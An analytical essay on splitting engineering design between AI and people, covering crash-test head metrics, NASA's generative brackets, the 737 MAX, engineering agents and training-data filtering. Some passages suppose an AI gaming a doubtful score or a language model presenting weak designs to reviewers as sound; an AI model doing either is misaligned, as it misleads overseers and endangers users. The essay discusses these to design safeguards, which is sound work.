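Some of the gaps are visible in the formula. It has no term for rotation, so a head that spins about its own centre with no linear acceleration scores zero. It also counts only the worst 15 milliseconds, so if a head strikes the airbag with a score of 650 and the door pillar a moment later with a score of 600, the result is still 650.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body that runs its own crash tests, has recorded low head injury scores in tests that looked bad on film. In its small overlap test, a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h. Sometimes the dummy's head slides past the airbag and strikes the door, the pillar or the instrument panel. Mueller and colleagues report head injury criterion (HIC) values of 82 to 651 for such tests, all below 700, which correspond to a risk of serious head injury of roughly zero to 14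 per cent.

To look for what HIC might miss, they compared it with the Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC), which NHTSA researchers based on how fast the head rotates. For each measure, they compared the average risk predicted in 138 tests with the rate of serious head injury among belted drivers in similar real crashes that were at least as severe as the tests.

| | Moderate overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
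| Rate in real crashes | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Average risk predicted from HIC | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Average risk predicted from BrIC | 27% | 32% |

HIC comes much closer to the true level of risk, but it ranks the two kinds of crash in the wrong order. BrIC ranks them correctly but overstates the risk by a factor of 7 for small overlap crashes and 22 for moderate overlap crashes. The real rates are based on only 17 seriously injured drivers, so neither comparison is precise. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the dummy exaggerates rotation or that the BrIC formula needs to be re-examined. NHTSA recorded both measures in a 2021 crash test, which is a sensible way to use BrIC while it is not yet trusted. Putting BrIC into an AI's specification would be riskier, because the AI might reduce real protection to improve a doubtful score.

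A specification with only HIC would also allow the AI to protect the head in ways that injure the neck. NHTSA has separate limits for the neck, chest and thigh, but even these can make a design worse. When the agency proposed a stricter combined index for chest injury, some commenters objected that car makers would meet it with more aggressive airbags or softer vehicle structures, leaving people worse off in real crashes. NHTSA kept separate limits for chest acceleration and deflection until it had more data.

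### Is HIC a human model?

HIC predicts what happens to people, so in the broadest sense it is a human model. For a divided pipeline, the question is whether HIC brings any of the dangers that made Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep such models out of AI.

There is a fair case that it does. People want to walk away from crashes, and HIC is only a procedure for evaluating cars, so an AI that lowered the score by letting the head spin would be a clear example of the Goodhart problem that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. The regulator also tests cars with HIC, so once an AI has optimised a car against it, the government crash test can still show whether the simulation was accurate but can no longer independently check whether the car protects heads. A reader could also infer from the limits, 390 for one dummy and 700 for another, that some of the users are small and fragile and that somebody has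 decided how much risk they may run.

However, HIC contains no information about human judgment, so an AI could not use it to mislead an inspector. When a design exploits a gap in HIC, the gap is physical, so another instrument can find it, as the rotation sensors did. Instruments cannot find the gaps in a model of human approval this way.

The objection from manipulation is therefore weak here, but the objection about audits stands. The HIC formula models bodies, while the limit is a fixed number that an institution chose. The AI can meet that limit but cannot influence it, so the limit is much safer to hand over than an automated score that imitates a certifier. Engineers can give HIC to the AI as long as they also judge the finished design by something else, such as measured rotation, injuries in real crashes or a second dummy of a different size.

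### NASA's evolved structures

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland already designs some of its hardware in a way that resembles the physical half of a divided pipeline. Ryan McClelland, a research engineer there, uses commercial software to produce brackets, mounts and optical benches, which he calls evolved structures. People write the requirements, the software generates the part, and people check it.

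McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* describes how engineers encode a part's requirements. They draw "preserves", where material must exist, such as the metal around a bolt hole, and "obstacles", where it must not, such as the path of a light beam. They add the loads, fixed points, candidate materials, manufacturing method and an objective, usually the greatest stiffness for a given mass. The software repeatedly calculates the stresses and removes material that carries little load, until a bone-like shape remains.

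Several of these inputs began as facts about people. According to NASA's guide, complex assemblies may need space for technicians' hands, and engineers enter that space as an obstacle. A technician also has to reach each bolt with a tool, so the guide tells engineers to allow for Goddard's maximum tool angle of 15 degrees and to leave a clear depth of at least twice the bolt's length. The possibility that an astronaut will kick the part becomes a force in a load case separate from launch. In each case the software receives only a shape or a force.

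The best-documented example is a bracket for EXCITE, a telescope that hangs from a balloon to study planets around other stars. McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, lists six requirements:

1. Fit the four bolts of the mirror assembly that the bracket carries.
2. Fit three bolts on the back of the telescope.
3. Stay clear of the assembly and its light paths.
4. Survive the shock of the parachute opening, at 10 g vertically and 3 g sideways on a 1.35 kg assembly.
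5. Have a lowest natural frequency above 100 Hz, so that the instrument's cooler does not set it vibrating.
6. Weigh about 0.2 kg.

Two expert engineers worked on the bracket for two days and produced four versions. The first was too heavy, and the fourth met the requirements but was hard to manufacture. One engineer using the software spent about 30 minutes encoding the requirements, and the computation took about an hour. The best of the first three human designs reached 240 Hz per kilogram, compared with 740 for the software's machined version and 885 for its 3D-printed one.

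NASA makes similar claims for the method more broadly, reporting weight savings of up to two-thirds, designs in as little as an hour or two, and a prototype in hand within a week. McClelland (2023) puts the time from requirements to parts ready for fabrication at one to two days, and NASA's *Generative Design*, a page on Goddard's capabilities, claims three times the structural performance and a tenfold cut in development time and cost. All these figures come from the organisation that developed the method, and the detailed comparison covers a single bracket. Neither the two days nor the 30 minutes includes the work behind the six requirements, such as knowing that the cooler vibrates and working out how hard the parachute jerks. A pump maker should expect the saving to apply to designing the mechanism, not to the months spent finding out how nurses handle it.

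### What the reviewers have to catch

"The algorithms do need a human eye", McClelland told NASA, because they can make structures too thin. His guide describes more specific faults.

| Fault | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A bolt hole closes up | Nobody filled the hole with an obstacle | Add the obstacle and run the study again |
| A mount comes loose from the part | It carries less than a tenth of the load on other mounts | Raise its load or connect it by hand |
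| A local stress peak goes unseen | The software works with coarse blocks | Repeat the analysis on a finer mesh |
| A stress peak appears that is not real | The model treats a bolted surface as perfectly rigid, or contains a sliver | Read the stress one element away, or edit out the sliver |
| A load disappears from the analysis | Material grew over the surface that carried it | Protect the surface or attach the load elsewhere |

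Correcting a false stress peak takes the most judgement. In one of McClelland's examples, the analysis gives 232.5 megapascals at the edge of a bolted surface and 83 megapascals one element away. He considers it generally acceptable to use the lower figure. A reviewer who did the same with a real peak would approve a weak part.

Physical tests are still necessary. The three EXCITE brackets that Goddard vibrated had frequencies within 3 per cent of those predicted, but the brackets that it loaded to failure were generally far stronger than predicted. The machined bracket also outlasted the printed ones, although the analysis had predicted the opposite. These errors happened to be on the safe side.

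The guide also says engineers may have to adjust the target mass until the design "looks good" to an experienced engineer. This is outer-loop selection, because people keep changing the problem until they like the answer. It does little harm here because the optimiser has no information about what engineers like.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Every number in the EXCITE specification described something that instruments could measure. The Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, had a flight-control function whose safety depended on what pilots would do, and two of the aircraft crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 157. No AI designed the function, so the case is evidence about specifications, not about AI.

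The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned casings, and Boeing found that these pushed the nose up when the wing already met the air at a steep angle. To solve this physical problem, Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). When either of two sensors showed too steep an angle in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

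Boeing then had to rate the danger of MCAS acting when it should not. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counter it with ordinary movements of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls and follow memorised emergency procedures. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

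The rating turned a belief about people into a physical requirement, because it determines how strictly the manufacturer must design the systems behind a function. If a divided pipeline had produced MCAS, the AI would have received the requirements for a "major" hazard and produced a design that met them and passed every simulation. Asking the sorting question about different users would have revealed the problem, since the right rating changes if the pilots respond more slowly.

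Boeing did test its assumptions. Pilots sat in an engineering simulator while Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. But the test left out the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS. In a real aircraft, the same bad sensor reading also shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up messages that airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots in the simulator faced none of this. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, pilots assessed the hazards again in a motion simulator, and the hazard rating stayed the same.

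Three crews faced the failure in flight. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain cut power to the automatic trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and cut it again. His crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. The next crew, on flight 610, countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes before losing control during the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact, when MCAS activated again.

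The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. Boeing had followed official guidance in making those assumptions. In a joint 2002 study, industry and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, had warned that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, and its chairman stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions. The board also named system design, training and previous experience as influences on how people respond. So the mistaken assumptions explain how a dangerous function could pass its safety assessment, but they do not fully explain the crashes.

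### Keeping a record of assumptions

The NTSB asked the FAA to develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots, and to make using and documenting those tools part of certification. A firm with a divided pipeline can do something similar on a small scale by keeping a record with one line for each number that depends on people. The entries below are invented.

| Number in the specification | Human assumption | Evidence so far | Owner | Test before freezing |
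|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery lasts 4 hours | Patients rarely stay away from a socket for longer | 200 timed trips on two wards | Clinical lead | Lend patients a longer-lasting prototype and time them again |
| Low-battery alarm sounds 30 minutes before shutdown | Someone hears it and acts within 30 minutes | None | Alarm designer | Let a battery run down on a mock ward with other alarms sounding |
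| Door hinge withstands 60 newtons sideways | Staff sometimes fit the tubing out of line | Returned pumps with cracked hinges | Mechanical lead | Have nurses load tubing into a door fitted with a force sensor |

The evidence column must allow "none" as an entry. Most engineers can produce a plausible reason for any number, and entering one would hide that nobody has checked the number.

The owner should be a named person with the authority to reconsider the number. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for flight controls on all its models. Assumptions that general can easily end up with no owner, because each team inherits them from the last. The owner also has to be told when the design changes, since a number that was right for one version may be wrong for the next.

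Testing should come before the engineers freeze the number, because a bad result after that means redesigning the mechanism as well. The 737 MAX suggests that the test should start from the fault that would cause the problem in real life and include everything else that follows from it. For the pump, this means draining the battery rather than just playing the alarm through a speaker. Repeating a test after a design change is of little use if it leaves out the same effects as the first test.

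Engineers should also write down what happens if the assumption is wrong. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to predict pilots' responses better and also to reduce the harm when pilots do not respond as expected. If nobody answers the low-battery alarm, the pump might dim its screen to keep the drug flowing for another hour. The AI can design for that extra hour because it is a physical requirement.

McClelland's guide tells engineers to note the source of every requirement. This is good practice, but the resulting record contains a lot of information about how people behave, so in a divided pipeline the AI should receive only the numbers and any purely physical reasons for them. For instance, the guide explains that small components should have natural frequencies above 100 Hz because launch vibration mostly lies below that, which reveals nothing about anyone's judgment.

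### Needs that nobody wrote down

A record of assumptions covers only the numbers in the specification. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that explicit objectives usually leave out something people care about, and an optimiser makes such omissions more harmful. An engineer who designs a bracket by hand leaves metal in places out of habit, and some of it turns out to be useful as a handhold or a place to clip a cable. Software that removes every lightly loaded region will remove the handhold unless someone has listed it as a requirement. In a NASA podcast, McClelland said that AI can help wherever engineers can state good constraints and a good objective. For human-facing products, it is hard to know when the constraints are good enough.

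Goddard's engineers allow for needs they have forgotten. The guide recommends adding spare threaded holes in useful places, because people assembling an instrument often discover that they need somewhere to attach a cable or a blanket. It also suggests rehearsing the assembly with cheap plastic prototypes or in virtual reality, so that people can notice if a hand does not fit. A pump maker could similarly leave spare volume in the casing and have nurses handle a printed model before anyone orders tooling.

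Another safeguard is to keep some checks out of the specification. If the AI designs a car's restraints to meet HIC, the engineers can test the design for head rotation without telling the AI beforehand. A bad result shows that the specification left something out. To fix it, the engineers will probably have to add head rotation to the specification, and the AI will then optimise for it too. The specification will be better, but head rotation will no longer be an independent check, so the engineers need to keep finding new things to measure.

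## Choosing the AI system for the physical problems

An AI's training can include information about people even when the specification it receives leaves out users and regulators. Suppose two firms write the same specification for a pump mechanism. One gives it to a topology optimiser, the kind of software behind NASA's evolved structures, and the other gives it to a general language model that can write scripts and run simulations. Both can truthfully claim that their AI does only physics, while people choose the alarm, the screen and the first hospitals. But the language model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many attempts to persuade readers.

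### Limiting tasks and limiting knowledge

Both firms have limited the AI's tasks, but only the firm with the optimiser has also limited the AI's knowledge. Limiting tasks is worthwhile in itself because it keeps decisions with people, such as the engineer who chooses the error limit and answers to the regulator for it.

The benefit that Kumar and Garrabrant claimed for avoiding human models depends on limiting what the AI system knows about people, because a language model can make a design look better than it is. It might describe a marginal fatigue result in the same tone as a routine one, and could pick up that habit from human reports without anyone intending it.

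Limiting what the AI knows does not by itself keep decisions with people. An optimiser with no information about nurses would still choose the alarm's volume if engineers gave it a loudness formula and accepted the answer. A divided pipeline must limit both the AI's knowledge and its decisions, so anyone judging a claimed division should ask what developers trained the AI on and which decisions it makes.

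Some commercial developers want engineering AI to know more about people. In *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025) set out what their company, P-1 AI, expects of an AI that can do a human engineer's work. They want it to communicate naturally with human colleagues, and they say its designs must satisfy regulations and the preferences of people and organisations, among other things. A firm that bought such a system could still restrict its tasks, but it would have paid for knowledge of people that it didn't want the system to have.

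### Three kinds of system

| System | Information about people | What it can do | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimiser | Only what the specification implies | Solve one well-defined problem at a time | Engineers encode each problem and repair the links between programs |
| Model trained only on physical or mathematical data | Only what the data imply | Make fast predictions within one family of problems | Collecting data and training a new model for each family |
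| General language model directing engineering software | A great deal, from human text | Read documents, write scripts, plan and interpret simulations | Usage fees and the time engineers spend checking |

Conventional optimisers include topology optimisation and evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a set of designs and keeps the best over many generations. Neither needs training data. For a pump mechanism with known loads, an optimiser is the natural first choice.

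Its main weakness is the software around it. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) explains that aerospace firms connect their programs with scripts, graphical workflow managers or systems of expert rules, all of which need fixed interfaces. A script stops if a supplier sends loads in a new file format, and it may keep running and produce wrong answers if the supplier changes the units. Adding rules for every case makes the system so complicated that engineers call it a black box, even though every rule is written down.

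Protein language models are a good example of training on scientific data alone. ESM-2 learns to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained versions of it with up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). From sequences alone, such a model can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein and which distant parts of the chain touch. The sequences contain some information about which proteins interest biologists, but almost none about how an inspector reads a report.

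ESM-2 is a protein model, though, so it cannot interpret a pump specification or help design gears. Engineers also train small physical models, called surrogates, on simulation results, but each surrogate covers only one family of designs. The STEM AI plan would probably require a general engineering model trained without human text, and nobody appears to have trained one. Training on textbooks would still expose the model to information about how people think, because good textbook writers anticipate what readers will misunderstand.

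### Engineering.ai

Recent engineering agents use general language models because these are not narrow like surrogates or rigid like scripts. *Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to run five agents: a "Chief Engineer" and specialists in aerodynamics, noise, structures and optimisation. The agents plan the work and exchange files, while conventional programs do the calculations. FreeCAD draws the part, Gmsh divides it into small elements, OpenFOAM calculates the airflow and CalculiX calculates the stresses.

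In the main demonstration, a person asked for a light, quiet aluminium wing, 200 millimetres long and 100 millimetres from front to back, for a small drone. The person also specified a speed range and a minimum safety factor. The Chief Engineer agent retrieved 25 publications, selected four standard wing profiles and planned 12 airflow simulations. After the Chief Engineer had chosen a profile, the structural agent planned 432 arrangements of ribs, spars and skin. The process takes two to three hours, and no engineer intervened between the request and the result.

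Some of the design choices were human-facing judgments. To compare the profiles, the system gave aerodynamic efficiency a weight of 0.6 and low noise 0.4, although the request had asked it to focus on minimising noise. How much noise is acceptable depends on the people under the drone. Xu and colleagues credit the weighting to the Chief Engineer agent, but the same numbers appear in their published algorithm, so it is unclear whether the language model or the programmers chose them. The weighting did not affect how the profiles compared, because the noise formula gave all four the same level at each speed. The structural agent also supplied the flight loads, including a landing at three times gravity. In a divided pipeline, an engineer would have found out how hard owners land their drones and put that number in the specification.

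Xu and colleagues count a simulation as successful if it finishes without manual help, so their 100 per cent success rate does not establish that the answers were right. Their table gives a Reynolds number, which combines speed, size and viscosity and strongly affects how air flows around a wing, of 291,000 for the wing at 25 metres per second. But a wing of this size at that speed would have a Reynolds number of about 170,000 in ordinary air at sea level. They validated the airflow predictions against wind-tunnel data taken at a Reynolds number of 6 million.

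The main reported improvement also needs checking. A surrogate trained on 345 of the structural simulations predicted that a new design would have a peak stress of 224 megapascals, 18.1 per cent below the 274 megapascals of the best simulated design. The surrogate's uncertainty was 51 megapascals, about as large as the improvement. The published algorithm includes a stress simulation of the final design, but the figure Xu and colleagues report is the surrogate's prediction.

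They report that each simulation case uses 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, so a thousand cases would use 15 to 20 million. Smaller open-source models performed worse, and the large model occasionally suggested something physically implausible. They accept that conventional methods can be more efficient for simple, well-defined problems.

### DUCTILE

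DUCTILE gives the language model a narrower job. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tested it at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine components, on part of a strength analysis. A neighbouring component had changed, so the engine manufacturer supplied new loads for the structure at the rear of the turbine. The task was to turn these loads into input files for the stress software.

The language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the company's written procedure and the new files, proposed a plan, and wrote a script that called the company's load-processing tool. It identified all four differences between the new data and the previous delivery: the file format had changed, the units were imperial instead of metric, "left" and "right" had replaced "port" and "starboard", and the manufacturer had asked for a correction of 1.04 on the forces in one direction.

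The design principle is that a language model interprets and verified software calculates. But in practice, the model's script had to convert the units and apply the correction, so some of the important arithmetic was in new code that an engineer had to read.

Two engineers tried the system. One, who was used to such agents, approved a seven-step plan and inspected the script and output files at the end. The other was new to them and asked for one step at a time, checking each result before continuing. Both got the same output. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues then ran the agent ten more times on the same task, and it passed every time.

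The trial shows that a language model can handle ordinary changes in input that would break a script, and that it can work under close or loose supervision. By the statistical formula given with the results, ten passes out of ten support 95 per cent confidence only that the true pass rate on this task is at least 74 per cent. Demonstrating a pass rate of at least 90 per cent at the same confidence level would take 29 consecutive passes, and 99 per cent would take 299.

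The reference answer for the repeat runs came from the first engineer's session with the agent. A company expert had checked it independently, but if the agent made the same mistake every time and the expert missed it, all ten runs would still have passed. The same language model was used in a second check to judge whether each script handled the four changes, but the expert reviewed its assessments and agreed with them all.

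The trial can't show whether the agent saves time, because nobody did the task without it for comparison. Only two engineers took part, too few to represent the profession, and the task involved no drawing or meshing. The approach also depends on written procedures, and GKN's omitted steps that experienced engineers knew by heart. Those steps had to be added to the documents during the project.

DUCTILE is a good model for limiting the agent's tasks in a divided pipeline, because engineers supervise the work and make the final judgment, but it does not limit what the agent knows. The agent explains its plan in prose to the person who must approve it, and neither study examined whether these explanations make reviewers more lenient.

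### Keeping the language model's prose away from reviewers

A firm that wants a language model's flexibility could use it only to translate the specification into input files. A conventional optimiser would then produce the candidate designs, and the reviewers would receive the geometry and the solver's output without a summary by the language model. Someone other than the reviewers would read the language model's scripts.

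This arrangement is untested, but it removes the easiest way to make a weak design look good. A weak bracket could still look strong if, for example, the script omits the worst load case, so the engineers should list the load cases in the specification and confirm that every one appears in the results. Even then, this gives weaker protection than using an optimiser alone, because the work still involves a language model with knowledge of reviewers.

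### Filtering training data

A more ambitious solution would be to train a language model without the unwanted knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiments. The researchers filtered out text about hazardous biology and did not try to remove knowledge of people, so the results show only what filtering can do in a favourable case.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a weaker version passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept some of the harmless ones.

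Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, while random guessing would score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and they showed no visible loss of general ability. The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models, which means training them further on a smaller set of text, in this case about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it.

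Later experiments support the basic result. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering made it slightly worse at biology and not measurably worse at other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by alternating normal training with steps that made the model worse at medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

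Filtering training data is still cheap to reverse. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from ESM-2's training data, its predictions for viruses deteriorated, but fine-tuning restored them, even in the largest model, for about $80 of computing time. They estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining that text to be the harder part.

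A pump maker is unlikely to attack its own model in this way. A more relevant weakness is that the filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. If a colleague pastes nurses' complaints into the prompt, a model trained without such material could probably use it immediately. Even with a filtered model, the engineers would still need to keep such material out of the specification.

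### Why people are harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can display without precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a slightly different distinction, and considers filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

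Unlike knowledge of virology, knowledge of people is spread through almost all text. A news story shows what its writer thought would interest readers, and the warnings in a maintenance manual show which steps mechanics tend to skip. A filter strict enough to remove all such knowledge would leave very little to train on.

A model may also learn from small traces of a subject in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. Filtering might still remove particular material, such as guides to persuasion or a regulator's past decisions. Nobody in these experiments tried this, and a model without that material would still have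 learned about readers from the rest of its training data.

A firm that is offered a model "without human knowledge" could test the claim. Its engineers could collect pairs of old reports on designs that had the same measured performance, but where reviewers approved one and rejected the other. They could then ask the model to pick the approved design in each pair. If it does better than chance, it has probably learned something about reviewers, but it may have that knowledge even if it does no better, since a different prompt might bring it out. The engineers should run the test on a separate copy of the model and then delete the copy, because the old reports would teach it about their reviewers.

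## Estimating how much human review slows design

People have to judge whatever the AI produces, and a faster AI does not make them judge faster. Before a firm divides design work between AI and people, it can estimate the delay from how long each side's work takes and how much of that work each side will have to repeat because of the other's changes. The pump figures below are invented, and a firm would replace them with its own.

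### The limit set by the slow step

Suppose one design cycle for the infusion pump takes 15 working days. Physical work on the mechanism takes ten. Human judgment takes the other five, in which people handle the prototype, watch nurses use it and decide what to change. Now suppose an AI does the physical work 100 times faster, in a tenth of a day.

speed-up = (10 + 5) ÷ (0.1 + 5) = 15 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 2.9

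Even if the AI took no time, human judgment would still take five days, so the 15-day cycle could become at most 15 ÷ 5 = 3 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Making the AI ten times as fast would shorten the cycle only from 5.1 days to 5.01.

The ceiling is only as reliable as the estimates of ten days and five. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 860 Microsoft software developers, cites earlier research in which developers spent about a tenth of their day writing code. If everything else stayed the same, an AI that wrote all of that code instantly would make them only 1.1 times as fast. Engineers who say that a mechanism takes ten days may likewise be counting meetings and waits for parts, which the AI does not shorten. Using the AI also creates new work for people, such as checking its simulations and choosing among its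 candidates. If this adds two days, the pump's cycle takes 7.1 days and the gain falls to 2.1.

A fast AI also makes it much more tempting to cut the human step.

| | Full human step | Human step halved | Gain from halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 15 days | 12.5 days | 1.2 times |
| With the AI | 5.1 days | 2.6 days | Almost 2 times |

Halving the human step saves 2.5 days per cycle in both cases. Without the AI, that lets the firm complete 24 cycles in 300 working days instead of 20. With the AI, it completes about 115 instead of 59. Managers had little reason to hurry the trials with nurses before, but with the AI those trials are almost the only step left to shorten, and the easiest way to shorten them is to judge less carefully. Firms can resist this pressure, but they should expect it as soon as they start using the AI.

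### Work that comes back

The estimate so far counts each side's work only once. In practice, if a nurse needs two hands to close the door, the mechanism goes back for redesign, and the new mechanism may change the noise that the alarm designers had allowed for. *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* (Smith and Eppinger, 1995), which *Management Science* published in 1997, shows how to add up this rework. Robert Smith was an industrial engineer at the University of Washington, and Steven Eppinger, who is not the Eppinger who wrote on head injuries, worked at MIT's school of management.

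Their method replaces the marks in a design structure matrix with numbers. Each number gives the share of one task that engineers must redo after another task has been done in full. Smith and Eppinger call the result a work transformation matrix, A. Multiplying A by the work in one round gives the rework in the next, so the total is:

total work = (I + A + A² + A³ + …) × first pass = (I − A)⁻¹ × first pass

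Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the work unchanged. With only physical and human work, the formula can be solved on a pocket calculator. Let p be the share of the physical work that the AI must redo because of changes in the human work, and h the share of the human work that people must redo because of changes in the physical work.

physical passes = (1 + p) ÷ (1 − p × h)

human passes = (1 + h) ÷ (1 − p × h)

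Suppose p is 50 per cent and h is 40 per cent. After the first pass, the AI has to redo 50 per cent of its work and people have to redo 40 per cent of theirs. That rework causes more rework, equal to 20 per cent of a pass on each side, then 10 per cent for the AI and 8 per cent for people, and so on. In total, the AI makes 1.875 passes and people make 1.75, so the five days of judgment become 8.75. If both shares are 80 per cent, each side makes five passes and the judgment takes 25 days. If both are 90 per cent, each side makes ten passes and the judgment takes 50 days.

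The process never settles if each round creates at least as much work as it completes. For two kinds of work, this happens when p × h reaches 1, for example when both shares are 100 per cent. A share can exceed 100 per cent if a change takes more work than the original task, perhaps because the firm has to scrap its tooling. For larger matrices, the process settles only if the largest eigenvalue of A, which sets the rate at which the rework shrinks or grows, is below 1. Smith and Eppinger interpret a failure to settle as a sign that no technically feasible solution exists or that the designers will not compromise. They suggest abandoning such a project or changing its specifications. A pump team would be in this position if no mechanism could meet both the error limit and the mass limit, and nobody would relax either. A team using an AI might be slow to notice, because hundreds of new candidates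 every morning look like progress.

### Waiting for the AI

Smith and Eppinger assume that everyone works on every coupled task in every round. They also assume that rework is proportional to the work in the previous round and that the proportions never change, though they admit that these two assumptions are harder to support with observations. The first assumption matters most here, because an AI that works overnight and people who work by day can easily take turns.

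If people wait for a finished mechanism before judging it, their first pass uses real results instead of guesses, so they have less to redo. With the same shares of 50 and 40 per cent, the human work comes to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 passes, and the physical work to 1.625. The table compares the elapsed time for both ways of working. When both sides work at once, each round takes as long as the slower side.

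| | Both sides work at once | People wait for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 18.75 days | 22.5 days |
| With the AI | 8.75 days | 6.4 days |

Without the AI, people lose more time than they save by waiting for the mechanism before they design the screen. The AI cuts the wait to a tenth of a day, and waiting then spares them half a pass of rework. A firm that has always designed the two side by side should therefore reconsider when it brings in a fast AI. People must still write the specification first, and they can do some of their work without waiting for the mechanism, such as finding out how long patients are away from a socket.

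### The brakes at General Motors

Smith and Eppinger tried their method on the design of brake systems at General Motors, where 28 of more than 100 design parameters depended on one another in loops. They asked the engineers how strongly each parameter depended on the others and scored a strong dependence as 0.5, a medium one as 0.25 and a weak one as 0.05.

The engineers believed that noise, pulsation and wear controlled the pace of the work. In the calculation, the parameters that determine stopping distance needed the most passes, with 7.2 for the car's deceleration and 5.9 for the force on the pedal. But General Motors could simulate stopping performance well, so these passes took little time. The next group of parameters concerned heat, a factor in all three of the engineers' problems. The width of the brake rotor, for example, needed only 3.4 passes, but engineers could not simulate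 heat well and had to run slow tests in the laboratory or on the road.

In the pump, the AI's mechanism corresponds to the stopping distance, and the trials with nurses correspond to the heat tests. The pump team therefore has to multiply each count of passes by the time a pass takes, because the count alone would be misleading.

Smith and Eppinger recommend either making iterations faster or having fewer of them. General Motors chose faster iterations and started research on better thermal models. A pump firm could speed up human judgment this way only by replacing the nurses with a model, which raises the problems that the division of work is meant to avoid. Until the firm has settled whether any such model is acceptable, it has to rely mainly on having fewer iterations.

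### What happened to software review

Software firms have already had to review far more work than before. Programmers usually submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague should check before the code is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

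At one company, each active developer submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, while the typical request grew from 35 lines to 61. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
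|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The typical reviewer gave no more considered judgment when the volume doubled. Requests that received written comments also took longer to finish. Before the increase, nine in ten of them were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered only because more requests went through without written comments.

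He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were not especially likely to follow AI-written code with a repair. But these measures miss some defects and any long-term difficulty in maintaining the code, so the loss of review may have caused problems that have not yet appeared. The study also covers only one company, an unusually favourable case with no limits on spending for AI tools.

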